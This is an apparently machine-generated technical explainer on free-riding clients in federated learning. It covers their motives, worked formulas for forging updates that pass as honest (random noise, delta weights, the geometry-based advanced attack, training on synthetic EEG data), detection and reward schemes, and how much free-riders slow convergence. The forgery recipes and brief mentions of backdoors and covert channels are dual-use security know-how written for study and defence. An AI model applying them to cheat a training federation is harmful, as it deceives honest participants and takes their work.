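# Free-riding clients in federated learning: taking the shared model without training, and slowing those who train

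## What a free-riding client is and why it is counted as poisoning

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without any of them handing the data over. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changed copy. A coordinator merges the copies into a shared model, which every party receives. Nobody else sees a party's data or observes its training. A free-riding client exploits this by skipping the training and sending the coordinator a forgery that looks like a trained copy, and it still receives the shared model.

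Security researchers usually treat free-riding as an attack, and at least one survey classifies it as poisoning, in which a participant tampers with the data or parameters that go into a model. The label is slightly odd, because a free-rider wants the model to turn out well.

### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name. They had mobile phones in mind, whose typed text and photographs are useful for training and often too private to collect. Their vocabulary has stuck. A client is a participant that holds data, and the server is the coordinator. Training runs in rounds, and each round has the same steps:

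1. The server sends the current global model to some or all of the clients. The model is a list of numbers, its parameters, and the symbol θ stands for the whole list.
2. Each client k starts from θ and trains on its own examples, often going through them several times. It ends with somewhat different parameters, θₖ. The change it has made, Uₖ = θₖ − θ, is its update.
3. The clients send their results to the server, which combines them into a new global model.

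The standard combining rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg. It is a weighted average in which a client with nₖ training examples, out of n among all the clients taking part, has the weight nₖ/n:

θ(new) = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · θₖ = θ + Σₖ (nₖ/n) · Uₖ

Suppose three hospitals train a model with a single parameter, θ, which is now 2.0. Hospitals A and B hold 100 scans each and hospital C holds 200, so their weights are one quarter, one quarter and one half. After local training they return 2.4, 2.8 and 3.0. The new global model is 0.25 × 2.4 + 0.25 × 2.8 + 0.5 × 3.0 = 2.8. In a real model, the server averages every parameter in this way. The smallest network that McMahan and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits had 199,210 parameters.

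To set the weights, the server has to trust the counts that clients report. Hospital C declares that it has 200 scans, and the server cannot easily check this because it never sees the scans. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) therefore drops the weights and takes a simple average over clients, so that no client gains influence by overstating its count.

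How similar honest clients' updates look depends on how the data are distributed among the clients. If the examples were assigned at random, each client would hold a fair sample of the whole. This is called the IID ("independent and identically distributed") case, and any other arrangement is non-IID. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists several ways in which clients can differ. One hospital may have far more scans than another, or see mostly fractures where another sees mostly tumours. Its scanner may produce different-looking images of the same condition, or its radiologists may label the same image differently. Real federations probably mix all of these differences. Most experiments imitate only differences in the mix of labels, because a researcher can produce them by splitting a standard dataset by label. The distribution matters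 for detecting free-riders because a forged update can stand out when honest updates resemble one another, as they do on IID data, but on non-IID data the honest updates already differ.

The other distinction concerns who the clients are. In cross-device federated learning they are phones or other gadgets, and the widest range that Avent and colleagues give goes up to ten billion of them. A typical device takes part in a given training task only once and has no identifier that the server can use. Google's mobile keyboard was an early example. In cross-silo federated learning the clients are organisations such as hospitals, banks or drug companies, usually no more than a hundred of them according to *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022). The server can identify each one, and they take part round after round. The server can therefore build up a history of each client,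 and its operator can confront a client whose history looks wrong, neither of which is generally possible with phones that take part once.

### What a free-rider wants

In *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, Lin, Du and Liu (2019) brought the term "free-rider" into federated learning from the study of public goods and peer-to-peer networks. They define a free-rider as a client that fakes its update and pretends it came from training on local data.

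This technical definition is narrower than the everyday sense. Avent and colleagues use "free-rider problem" for the worry that a competitor will contribute less and still receive the same final model. A small clinic that trains faithfully on forty scans fits that description, but it is not a free-rider in the technical sense because its update is real. A client that has no suitable data and trains on some other dataset to appear to contribute is a borderline case. Lin and colleagues set this case aside, arguing that the server could catch such a client by testing the submitted model on held-out examples. That test requires the server to have suitable examples of its own, and in many federations it does not.

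Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, state mathematically that the free-rider aims for training to converge to the same model the honest clients would have reached without it. The free-rider wants that model for itself, so damaging the training would worsen what it gets.

Free-riding is far from sabotage, as the example of the three hospitals shows. If C is a free-rider and returns the 2.0 it received, the global model moves to 2.3 instead of 2.8, a smaller move but still in the direction A and B were pulling. A saboteur in C's place might return −50 and drag the average down to −23.7. A third kind of attacker plants a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Saboteurs and backdoor attackers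 both need their submissions to change the model, whereas a free-rider only needs its submission to pass for an honest one.

Free-riders therefore benefit from being few. Nakamura assumes that they always make up less than half of the clients, because if they were a majority, the model would hardly improve and would not be worth taking. This is a convincing account of what free-riders would prefer, but a weaker prediction of how many there will be, because free-riders who act independently do not know how many others there are.

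### Motives and types

Lin and colleagues suggest two reasons a client might forge updates. It may have no usable data, either because it owns none or because it worries about exposing what it owns, or it may want to save computing time. Where the federation pays its participants, a successful forgery also earns money, and *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (2021) adds that a free-rider may then scale up its submission to claim more of the reward.

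For organisations the commercial reasons are probably stronger. Fraboni and colleagues point out that federations tend to form where data are scarce, and that a model trained on exclusive data can be worth a great deal. Its owners would normally sell access through a web service and limit the number of queries, but a free-rider gets the parameters themselves. A firm may also free-ride because honest training would improve a model that its competitors use. In a collaboration that runs for years, an honest participant can later stop contributing and go on downloading. Nakamura lists computing budgets, operational priorities, privacy concerns and competitive relations among the possible reasons.

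Researchers classify free-riders by the resources they have or by when they train. Wang, Chang and colleagues make the first distinction in *Assessing Anonymous and Selfish Free-rider Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022). An anonymous free-rider has neither private data nor the computing power to train a large model, and may be a fake participant set up only to obtain the parameters. A selfish free-rider is a genuine participant that has data and some computing power but withholds them. In the second classification, a static free-rider never trains, while a dynamic one trains honestly at first and stops later, perhaps intermittently.

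The two divisions overlap but are not the same, although Nakamura treats anonymous as meaning static and selfish as meaning dynamic. An anonymous free-rider is static because a client that has never had data cannot have trained honestly in the early rounds. A selfish one can be either, since a company with data may choose not to use them even at the start. Merging the two divisions leaves out the static selfish client, which is plausible because a real company could have real records to show an auditor without ever having trained on them.

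What a client possesses limits how convincing its forged updates can be. A selfish free-rider, for example, can do a little real training on public data and build on the result. Timing affects how useful a client's past behaviour is as evidence, because a detector that adds up behaviour over many rounds will keep crediting a dynamic free-rider for its honest early rounds.

### What participants in real federations report

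Nakamura supports the case for cross-silo detection with an interview study, *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025). Between May and September 2025, the researchers interviewed 21 people who work on cross-silo projects, mostly in healthcare and finance. The interviewees worked at organisations that hold data, companies that supply the software platforms, and research groups. Eleven worked on systems in production and the rest on proofs of concept.

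They did worry about unequal contribution. A major concern was that clients should benefit equally or fairly from the final model, and the participants with the least or poorest data often stand to gain the most from sharing. When people raised differences between clients' data, they often meant the volume. The usual remedy is for organisations of similar size to band together, agree to contribute roughly equally and all receive the same model. Methods exist for estimating what each client has contributed, but clients and platforms do not actively consider them. Kuo and colleagues found one real-world use, by academic researchers who ran the estimate on a system separate from the clients' network.

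These federations rely on contracts and established relationships. Every person interviewed described projects among organisations that already knew each other, under contracts covering the training protocol, the data each side must bring, the use of the model and the penalties for violation. In every deployment, a single trusted party handled coordination. Kuo and colleagues observe that the contracts add no defence against an attack. They give the injured side a legal means of retaliation, which is useful only once somebody has noticed the injury. Requiring each client to bring a similar amount of data doesn't solve this problem, because a selfish free-rider has the data and can meet the requirement without training on it.

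The interviews reported by Kuo and colleagues include worries about fairness but no account of a participant forging its updates, and the research literature does not seem to contain a documented case of free-riding in a working system either. The free-riders in the experiments of Lin, Fraboni, Wang and Nakamura are all simulated. This is weak evidence that free-riding is rare, because a competent free-rider would leave no record if systems rely on contracts to prevent free-riding and hardly anybody estimates contributions. Nobody knows how common free-riding is, and the case for guarding against it rests on clients having the motive and opportunity to do it.

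### Free-riding as a kind of poisoning

*A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) counts free-riding as poisoning. It defines a poisoning attack as one in which the attacker achieves illegal purposes by tampering with training data or model parameters, and gives stealing a model as an example of such a purpose. Forging an update is tampering with parameters, so free-riding fits the definition whether or not it harms the model.

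They first divide poisoning into targeted attacks, which go after one subtask of the model, and untargeted attacks, which do not. They then split the untargeted attacks into disruption and exploitation, and rate the risk of each kind:

| Class | Attack | What the attacker is after | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Backdoor | A chosen answer whenever a trigger appears | High |
| Targeted | Label reversal | Confusion of one class with another, through relabelled training examples | High |
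| Targeted | Partial corruption | Worse results on one subtask | Medium |
| Untargeted | Disruption | Training that never converges | High |
| Untargeted | Exploitation | Illicit use of the federated system itself | Low |

Exploitation, which the survey's table calls "utilization", includes two attacks. One is free-riding, listed as "hitchhiking". The other is a covert channel between two clients who are not supposed to communicate, which Costa, Pinelli and colleagues (2021) built in *Covert Channel Attack to Federated Learning Systems*. The sender trains on doctored examples, and the receiver reads one bit from their effect on the global model. The other participants notice almost nothing. A later design, in *Covert Communication Based on the Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (2023), carries 10,000 bits.

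Free-riding is not a perfect fit for the category of untargeted attacks, which Liang and colleagues introduce as attempts to corrupt or manipulate the model. A free-rider would rather do neither. Other surveys classify it differently. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, give free-riding its own heading. So does *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), although its summary table groups free-riders with backdoors. *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* places them among attacks on availability and describes their random updates as lowering the quality of the model. This last view contradicts Liang and colleagues only in part, because people use "free-rider" both for a client that submits random numbers and for one that returns a near-copy of the global model, and the first can do damage that the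 second does not.

The low rating is also questionable. It appears to be based on damage to the model, which is only one of the things a federation can lose. Fraboni and colleagues note that it can also lose the intellectual property in the model and the privacy of the honest clients' data, since anyone who holds the parameters can try to reconstruct information about the training examples. Wang and colleagues add that unfairness may drive away the participants with the largest and best datasets. A consortium of drug companies might well care more about these losses than about a point of accuracy.

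About free-riding itself, Liang and colleagues make three claims, all within a few sentences:

1. It has no serious effect on the utility of the model.
2. It seriously slows convergence, so that training needs more rounds to arrive at a good model.
3. No specific defences against it exist, because its purpose is covert and it destroys little.

The second claim would matter most to whoever pays for the training. Avent and colleagues give 500 to 10,000 rounds, over one to ten days, as typical for a model trained on phones, and each extra round uses more of the honest clients' computing time and network traffic. Yet Liang and colleagues do not quantify "seriously", and the work they cite for the attack, by Lin and colleagues, gives no figure either. Lin and colleagues ran all their experiments on handwritten digits with a two-layer network and measured how well various detectors separate free-riders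 from honest clients. They did not compare the speed of training with and without free-riders. The third claim fits poorly with the same citation, since much of that paper is about a detector they designed specifically to catch free-riders.

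## How updates are forged without training

The server gives a free-rider most of what it needs to forge an update. It sends out the current global model each round, and a client that saves each copy can see how honest training has changed the parameters. Nakamura assumes that a free-rider also knows the architecture, loss function, learning rate and combining rule, which any client needs for honest training, but cannot see other clients' data. The published forgeries differ mainly in how much of this information they use.

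In the formulas below, θ(t) is the global model at the start of round t, and U is the update that a client submits in that round. In some systems clients send whole models instead of updates, but this makes no difference to a forger, because the server subtracts θ(t) to get the update.

### Zeros and noise

In plain free-riding the client sends back the model it received:

U = 0

In plain free-riding, a client returns the shared model unchanged. This takes no computation or knowledge, but it works only if the server doesn't check the updates. Fraboni and colleagues, who named the method, point out that the server can subtract the model it sent from the one it got back and find a difference of exactly zero in every round. Plain free-riding is mainly useful to researchers as a baseline.

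Lin and colleagues begin one step up, with random weights. The free-rider fills an update of the right dimensions with numbers drawn uniformly from a fixed range:

each entry of U ~ Uniform[−R, R]

The forger has to choose R, and Lin and colleagues assume that it has trained similar models before and can guess well. In their experiments on handwritten digits, with 99 honest clients and one free-rider, R = 0.0001 gave an update whose entries were visibly less spread out than those of the honest updates. With R = 0.001, the standard deviation of the forged update was practically indistinguishable from that of the honest ones after about round 10, but not before, because R is fixed while the spread of honest updates changes as training goes on.

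Disguised free-riding deals with this by shrinking the noise. Fraboni and colleagues treat the result of honest local training as an expected model plus a random disturbance. The disturbance arises because stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, computes each step from a small random batch of examples. As the model comes to fit the data, the disturbance gets smaller. The free-rider imitates the disturbance and leaves out the learning:

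U = σt^(−γ) · ε, with each entry of ε drawn from a standard normal distribution

Here σ sets the size of the noise and γ sets how fast it fades. To choose σ, the free-rider waits until it has received two global models and uses the standard deviation of the entries in their difference. Fraboni and colleagues also tried three times that value, and tried 0.5, 1 and 2 for γ. If σ is 0.5, the noise in round 10 has a standard deviation of 0.158 when γ is 0.5, 0.05 when γ is 1, and 0.005 when γ is 2.

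A forger would ideally derive the noise level from the curvature of its loss function and the variance of its gradients. Both depend on data it does not have, so it uses the power law instead, and Fraboni and colleagues leave open how best to tune it. They prove that, under their assumptions, training still converges in expectation to the honest clients' model at any noise level. A badly chosen σ is therefore more likely to expose the forger than to keep it from obtaining that model.

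Random weights and disguised free-riding can both produce an update of about the right size, but no choice of R, σ or γ can make it point in the right direction. In a model with hundreds of thousands of parameters, a random vector is almost exactly at right angles to any given direction, including the direction in which the honest clients are moving.

### Recycling the last global change

The delta-weights attack, which Lin and colleagues introduced, gets the direction from the honest clients themselves. The free-rider subtracts the previous global model from the current one:

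U = θ(t) − θ(t−1)

The server made θ(t) by adding the average of last round's updates to θ(t−1), so the difference between the two models is that average. (Lin and colleagues reverse the subtraction because their clients send gradients, which the server subtracts.) If the server scales each step by a global learning rate η, the forged update is η times the average, so at η = 0.3 it is less than a third of the size it should be.

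To forge an update with delta weights, a client needs only two successive global models, so it can start in the second round. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues associate Gaussian noise with anonymous free-riders and delta weights with selfish ones, but a client with no data and very little computing power can also compute delta weights by subtracting one model from the other.

After the first few passes through the data, parameters change little from one round to the next, so last round's average update is a fair imitation of an honest update in this round. Lin and colleagues expect it to get past a server that checks whether submissions reduce performance on validation data. However, the server can detect it in other ways, partly because averaging smooths out the differences between clients' updates. When Lin and colleagues gave each honest client only one or two of the ten digits, each client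 strongly changed a particular set of parameters, and the forged average had a visibly lower standard deviation than any honest update. Two free-riders who use the method in the same round submit identical updates. The server also holds both global models and can do the same subtraction, which Nakamura uses as the basis for a detector.

The method also relies on the client receiving every global model. If clients join only some rounds, the free-rider's two latest models may be several rounds apart, so their difference combines several rounds of training. The free-rider can divide this difference by the number of rounds, but Lin and colleagues found that the result resembles an honest update less than the difference between two consecutive models does.

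Their remedy for identical and overly smooth updates is to add noise:

U = θ(t) − θ(t−1) + N(0, σ)

Each free-rider draws its own noise, so no two submissions match, and the noise also raises the standard deviation to the level of honest updates. For the digit-recognition network, σ = 0.001 was among the best choices. The free-rider has to guess σ, as it did R, but a wrong guess now spoils only part of the disguise. In 2026 Nakamura still tests detectors against random weights, delta weights, delta weights with noise, and noise added to the global model, as well as a new variant of the noisy delta that spreads the forgery over imaginary local training steps.

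Wang and colleagues' anonymous free-rider also uses the record of past models. It sends Gaussian noise in the first round and afterwards predicts its next parameters with Adam, a common training algorithm that uses running averages of past gradients and of their squares to set the size and direction of each step. The printed algorithm requires the gradient of a loss function, which a client without data cannot compute. In the accompanying text, the free-rider calculates the deviation between parameters from different rounds, which presumably takes the gradient's place. On one measure of how far the federation's loss curve strays from an all-honest run, the method improved on Fraboni's noise by up to 49.81%.

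For selfish free-riders, Wang and colleagues replace the noise sent in the first round with one real round of training on a public dataset. This is meant to evade a defence that scores each client's reputation and expels those who fall below a threshold, because a nonsense update in the first round immediately gives a client a bad score. The first round is difficult for every forger because there is no earlier global model to subtract and nothing yet from which to estimate σ.

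### The geometry of honest updates

Zhu, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced Free-rider Attacks in Federated Learning*, asked what a forged update would have to look like beside several honest ones. They begin with a modest correction to delta weights. Honest updates shrink as the model approaches its final state, so last round's change is slightly too long. The scaled delta attack assumes that the shrinkage continues at its latest rate. If D(t) is the delta-weights forgery for round t, and D(t−1) the one for the round before, the new forgery is:

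U = D(t) · ‖D(t)‖ / ‖D(t−1)‖

The bars denote a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The forger now needs three successive global models. Zhu and colleagues regard the result as good for convergence but easy to detect, because it still imitates an average client that no real client matches.

To see how real clients differ from the average, suppose that they all have IID data. Each client has its own best model, θᵢ, which fits its own examples. These models are scattered around the final global model, θ*, at a typical distance ε. In every round, each client moves the current global model towards its own θᵢ. This change has a part shared by all clients, towards θ*, and a private part, from θ* to θᵢ.

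At the start of training, the global model is far from θ*, so the shared part of each update dominates and all clients' updates point in nearly the same direction. The shared part then shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), where λ is the speed of convergence, while the private part stays the same. Near the end, the updates consist almost entirely of their private parts, which point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel when the server averages them.

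Zhu and colleagues express this through the cosine of the angle β between two honest updates, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

E(cos β) ≈ C² / (C² + e^(2λt))

C is the distance from the initial model to θ*, divided by ε. The formula follows from the picture above. In units of ε, the shared part has length Ce^(−λt) and the private part has length 1. Two clients' private parts are at right angles to each other and to the shared part, so the cosine is C²e^(−2λt) / (C²e^(−2λt) + 1), which is equivalent to the formula. For example, with C = 10 and λ = 0.05, the expected cosine is 0.99 at the start, 0.93 after 20 rounds, 0.5 after 46 and 0.03 after 80.

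The angle also determines how much longer a single update is than the average of all n:

‖Uᵢ‖ / ‖average‖ = √( n² / (n + (n² − n) · cos β) )

With 50 clients, an honest update is as long as the average update when all updates are parallel, 1.4 times as long when the cosine between them is 0.5, and about 7 times as long when they are at right angles. This is why plain delta weights become conspicuous late in training, when the forged update may be only a seventh as long as an honest one. Zhu and colleagues also show that the difference between an honest update and the average is at right angles to the average.

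This last result is convenient for a forger, because random noise in a high-dimensional space is also at right angles to nearly everything. The advanced attack therefore starts from the scaled delta and adds Gaussian noise φ of the missing length, which Pythagoras's theorem supplies:

‖φ‖ = √( n² / (n + (n² − n) · cos β) − 1 ) · ‖scaled delta‖

The forger spreads the noise over a randomly chosen subset of the parameters. It adds hardly any early in training, but near convergence, with 50 clients, the noise is seven times as long as the scaled delta and makes up nearly the whole update. Zhu and colleagues compared forged and honest updates by cosine, length and standard deviation, and the advanced attack's updates resembled honest ones on all three.

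This attack requires a much better-informed forger. The forger has to know the number of clients, and it estimates λ from how quickly the global changes have shrunk since the first round. It cannot estimate C from the global models in this way, so in the experiments it trained honestly for the first several rounds to work out C, presumably by comparing its own real updates with the global change. Zhu and colleagues describe the attack as within reach of "a highly constrained adversary", but that is hard to reconcile with their experiments, where the attacker was a dynamic free-rider with real data.

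The geometry also applies only to IID data. If clients have very different data, their updates have no fixed relation to one another and the formulas do not hold. Zhu and colleagues used the attack in that setting anyway, arguing that a forgery is harder to detect when honest updates vary widely. That is plausible, but then avoiding detection no longer depends much on calculating the noise carefully.

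### The forgeries side by side

Suppose a federation of five clients trains a model with three parameters, and the server has sent out these global models:

- θ(8) = (0.32, −0.16, 0.67)
- θ(9) = (0.42, −0.26, 0.72)
- θ(10) = (0.50, −0.30, 0.80)

The last global change, θ(10) − θ(9), is (0.08, −0.04, 0.08), with a length of 0.12. The change before it had a length of 0.15, so the scaled delta is the last change multiplied by 0.12/0.15 = 0.8. With n = 5 and an expected cosine of 0.375 between two honest updates, the noise formula gives √(25/12.5 − 1) = 1, so the advanced forger adds noise of the same length as the scaled delta.

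For random weights, R is 0.1. The disguised free-rider uses σ = 0.5 and γ = 1, so its noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in round 10. The noise on the delta has a standard deviation of 0.03. Random vectors in three dimensions can point anywhere, so to mimic a large model, the example uses draws that are nearly at right angles to the last global change for the two pure-noise methods, and a draw exactly at right angles to it for the advanced attack.

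| Method | Update submitted in round 10 | Length | Cosine with the last global change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest training | (0.12, 0.04, 0.05) | 0.136 | 0.74 |
| Plain free-riding | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | undefined |
| Random weights | (−0.06, 0.04, 0.09) | 0.115 | 0.06 |
| Disguised free-riding | (0.06, 0.02, −0.04) | 0.075 | 0.09 |
| Delta weights | (0.08, −0.04, 0.08) | 0.120 | 1.00 |
| Delta weights plus noise | (0.10, −0.01, 0.04) | 0.108 | 0.89 |
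| Scaled delta | (0.064, −0.032, 0.064) | 0.096 | 1.00 |
| Advanced attack | (0.096, −0.096, 0.000) | 0.136 | 0.71 |

The noise-only forgeries are too weakly related to the direction of training, and the pure deltas follow it too closely. Delta weights plus noise comes closer to an honest update, but the forger guessed the noise level. The advanced forgery matches the honest update in length and nearly in angle. Its individual values look nothing like the honest client's, but the cosine between the two updates is 0.42, about what one would expect between two honest clients in this federation.

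### Training on synthetic data

None of these forgers trains beyond a few opening rounds. *Deceptive Synthetic Updates* (Lee, Gong and Kang, 2025) describes a free-rider that trains in every round the server selects it for, but on invented data. The task is to classify sleep stages from EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity.

The free-rider prepares its dataset once, before training begins. It takes each of its real recordings, typically 3,000 measurements long, rescales it to zero mean and unit variance, and cuts it into chunks of 64 measurements. It feeds each chunk to a forecasting model that someone else has trained on other time series, and uses it to predict the next 64 values. It then joins the forecasts and rescales them to make a fake recording, which it gives the real recording's label. The free-rider then trains on the fakes as an honest client would train on the originals.

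Lee and colleagues split the data unevenly among 100 clients, and the server picked ten at random in each of 50 rounds. They tested four forecasting models, two from the TimesFM family and two from the Chronos family, and repeated every run with five random seeds. With only honest clients, FedAvg reached 77.38% accuracy. When 30 of the 100 clients were free-riders, accuracy changed by less than 1% in relative terms, and with Chronos it rose slightly. With 70 free-riders, the relative loss ranged from 4.1% for the larger Chronos model to 9.5% for the smaller TimesFM model, and training took up to 39 rounds to settle instead of 17. Across six training schemes, accuracy fell by 0.5% to 1.7% with 30% free-riders and by 6.1% to 17.1% with 70%.

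When all 100 clients were free-riders, FedAvg's accuracy fell to 27.93% with the larger TimesFM model and to 35.97% with the larger Chronos model. Lee and colleagues measure this fall from a baseline of 80.71% with honest clients, not the 77.38% they give elsewhere for FedAvg, and do not explain the difference. The other five schemes ended between 34.91% and 44.63%.

They conclude that the attack "successfully deceives" current federated learning methods, but they measured only accuracy and ran no detector against it. They also did not run the obvious comparison, in which the same 70 clients send back the global model unchanged. Without it, it is unclear whether the synthetic updates helped the model a little or just did no harm while 30 honest clients trained it. The collapse with no honest clients suggests that the fake updates carry some usable information but not much.

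If such a client has promised its data but trains on a fabrication, it takes the model under false pretences, and it seems fair to call it a partial free-rider. It withholds the original signal, which in a federation of hospitals is what the others joined for, and computation spent on something else doesn't replace it. The label is debatable because the client trains as much as the others and also has to run the forecaster. It also starts from real recordings and keeps their real labels, so some of its data does reach the model in garbled form. Its motive is probably to keep its data secret rather than to save computation.

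Lin and colleagues propose testing updates on held-out examples to catch clients who train on the wrong data. This is a good test if the data are unrelated to the task, since a client that trains on photographs of animals will not produce an update that helps to read EEGs. Some of Wang and colleagues' results support this. In a federation learning to classify small colour photographs, their selfish free-riders confused the reputation-based defence about twice as much after training on such photographs as after training on handwritten digits.

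The test is much weaker against synthetic data made to resemble real data, because a model trained on it may be somewhat worse at the task without being obviously useless. An honest client with unusual patients could look just as bad. By Lin and colleagues' account, the delta-weights attack, which takes only one subtraction, should also survive such a test. A validation set is therefore more likely to catch a client that trained on the wrong data than one that used this attack.

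### Fine-tuning language models

Nearly all of this work concerns small image classifiers. Federations now also fine-tune large language models, training a general model further on private text to adapt it to a field such as medicine or finance. Sending billions of parameters every round would be slow, so clients usually freeze the model and train an adapter. In the most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the adapter for a weight matrix W is a pair of much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, and clients exchange only B and A.

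An adapter is a list of numbers that the server averages, so every forgery above also works on adapters, but there is very little research on free-riding in this setting. Security work on federated language models has focused more on sabotage. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026), for example, trains a probe on labelled benign and malicious adapter updates to recognise clients who try to make the model unsafe.

*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) appears to contain the only direct test of free-riding. It proposes paying clients according to how well their updates agree. The server reduces each number in an update to its sign, plus or minus. It then pairs clients and counts how often their signs match on the same parameter. To remove agreement by chance, it subtracts how often one client's sign on one parameter matches the other's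 sign on a different parameter. A client that reports "plus" everywhere matches its partner equally often in both counts, so it earns nothing.

Witt and colleagues tried this on models of seven to eight billion parameters in four areas: general language, finance, medicine and programming. Each federation had 10 or 20 clients with IID data and ran for ten rounds, with two clients taking part in each round. Honest clients earned average rewards of about 0.21 to 0.45, depending on the area. Clients that submitted zeros, or random noise with the variance of an honest update, earned about zero. Clients that resubmitted their own update from two to five rounds earlier earned rewards between these, and older updates earned less. A client that reported honestly on three quarters of the parameters and randomly on the rest earned about half the honest reward.

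These results cover only the crudest free-riders. Of the methods tested, only sending zeros or noise requires no training. Resubmitting an old update requires having trained at some point, as does honest reporting on part of the parameters. Witt and colleagues did not test delta weights, which would probably earn a reward. A delta is the average of the previous round's updates, and a client's own update from two rounds before still agrees with what honest clients are now sending. The forger would need two successive adapters, which are easy to get if every client receives every version but hard to get if the server sends each version only to the two clients it has picked.

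A reward of zero also doesn't deter a client that joined to get the model, because the scheme only controls payment. An unpaid free-rider still receives the adapter each round unless the server separately excludes it.

In a related kind of system, strangers on the internet are already paid to train a language model together from scratch. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a live run that produced a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Anyone could register, with any hardware, and participants received cryptocurrency tokens according to the value of their updates. The payment system, Gauntlet, estimates the model's loss before and after applying an individual update. It also has a mechanism to ensure that participants perform unique computations, so that they cannot all be paid for the same work.

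*Covenant-72B* (2026) uses Gauntlet for a model of 72 billion parameters and describes a further check. Each participant has to train on an assigned portion of the data, and a validator compares how much the participant's update improves the model on a sample of that portion and on a sample of data assigned to others. Real training on the assigned data should improve the model more on the first sample. This check would be useful against Lee and colleagues' free-rider, which does compute its updates, but from synthetic data. The validator can run the check because it has access to the training data, which the server in a federation of hospitals or banks does not.

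## How much free-riders slow training

A client that sends back the model it received pulls the average towards that model. In the example of the three hospitals, a free-rider with half the weight cut one round's progress from 0.8 to 0.3. The honest clients can make up the lost progress later, because they start the next round from the new average and keep moving it in the same direction. Free-riding therefore mainly adds rounds to training, and a simple model gives an estimate of how many.

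### The arithmetic of one round

Fraboni and colleagues follow one parameter at a time and assume that each client's loss, plotted against that parameter, is roughly a parabola. The lowest point of client k's parabola is θₖ*, the value that best suits its own data. Each step of gradient descent on a parabola covers a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the lowest point. After a round of local training, and leaving out the random noise from the choice of batches, client k therefore ends up at

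θₖ = θₖ* + cₖ · (θ(t) − θₖ*), with cₖ = e^(−learning rate × curvature × number of local steps)

The number cₖ is the fraction of the distance that remains. Longer local training makes cₖ smaller. If five passes through the data leave 0.9 of the distance, twenty passes leave 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

When the server averages these results, the global model moves towards a single point θ*, the final model of the honest clients. Let e(t) = θ(t) − θ* be the error that remains at the start of round t. With honest clients only,

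e(t+1) = c · e(t)

where c, the honest contraction factor, is the weighted average of the clients' cₖ.

Now let free-riders hold a fraction κ of the total averaging weight. Plain free-riders return θ(t), so their part of the average still has the old error:

e(t+1) = (1 − κ) · c · e(t) + κ · e(t) = [κ + (1 − κ)c] · e(t)

A round without free-riders removes a fraction 1 − c of the error. A round with free-riders removes (1 − κ)(1 − c), where κ is their share of the weight. If they hold 30% of the weight, each round removes 30% less error. Disguised free-riding has the same average effect because its noise has a mean of zero.

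The number of rounds follows from the factor in brackets. To reduce the error a thousandfold takes ln(1000) / −ln(κ + (1 − κ)c) rounds:

| Free-rider share κ | Error factor per round, c = 0.5 | Rounds, c = 0.5 | Rounds, c = 0.9 | Rounds, c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 10 | 66 | 687 |
| 0.15 | 0.575 | 12.5 | 78 | 809 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 24 | 135 | 1,378 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 135 | 687 | 6,904 |

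When honest clients make slow progress (c close to 1), free-riders multiply the number of rounds by about 1/(1 − κ), which is 1.18, 2 and 10 for the three shares in the table. These are the smallest slowdowns possible in this model. At c = 0.5 the multipliers are 1.25, 2.4 and 13.5. The slowdown is greater when training is fast because the error factor cannot fall below κ. Even if the honest clients could reach the final model in a single round, a federation with κ = 0.5 would only halve its error each round.

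A small share of free-riders slows training modestly. If one of ten equal clients free-rides, training takes from 11% more rounds at c = 0.99 to 16% more at c = 0.5.

Fraboni and colleagues write that the speed of convergence is inversely proportional to the free-riders' relative size. This loosely describes their model, in which the speed of a slow training run is proportional to the honest share, 1 − κ, where κ is the free-riders' share. Doubling κ from 0.15 to 0.3 lowers the speed by less than a fifth, while doubling it from 0.45 to 0.9 lowers the speed by more than four fifths.

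### How a declared sample count sets the share

Under FedAvg, κ depends on how many examples the free-riders declare. Suppose five honest clients hold 1,000 examples each. A free-rider that declares 1,000 gets a share of one sixth. If it declares 5,000, its share is 0.5, and if it declares 45,000, 0.9. One client can therefore slow training as much as 45 free-riders that each declare 1,000.

A free-rider that only wants the model has an incentive to declare few examples. If it declared 100, its share would be 2% and the delay would be too small to notice. It has an incentive to declare more when the federation pays clients by declared contribution or admits only those above a minimum size.

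Nakamura uses a simple average over clients, which fixes κ at the number of free-riders divided by the number of clients. In the example, the lone free-rider's share is one sixth regardless of what it declares. An attacker could still raise its share by registering several fake clients, which is easier among anonymous phones than among organisations under contract.

### What the theorems establish about the final model

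The slowdown would matter less to a patient federation if it were sure to get the right model in the end. Fraboni and colleagues compare two training runs, one with free-riders and one with the same honest clients alone. Their main theorem for plain free-riding has a part about the average and a part about the spread. If θ̃ is the global model in the run with free-riders and θ the one in the honest run, then

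E[θ̃(t) − θ(t)] → 0 as t grows

so on average both runs end at the same model. The reason is visible in the formula for one round: the factor κ + (1 − κ)c is below 1 as long as somebody trains, so the error always dies out. If nobody trains, the model stays where it started.

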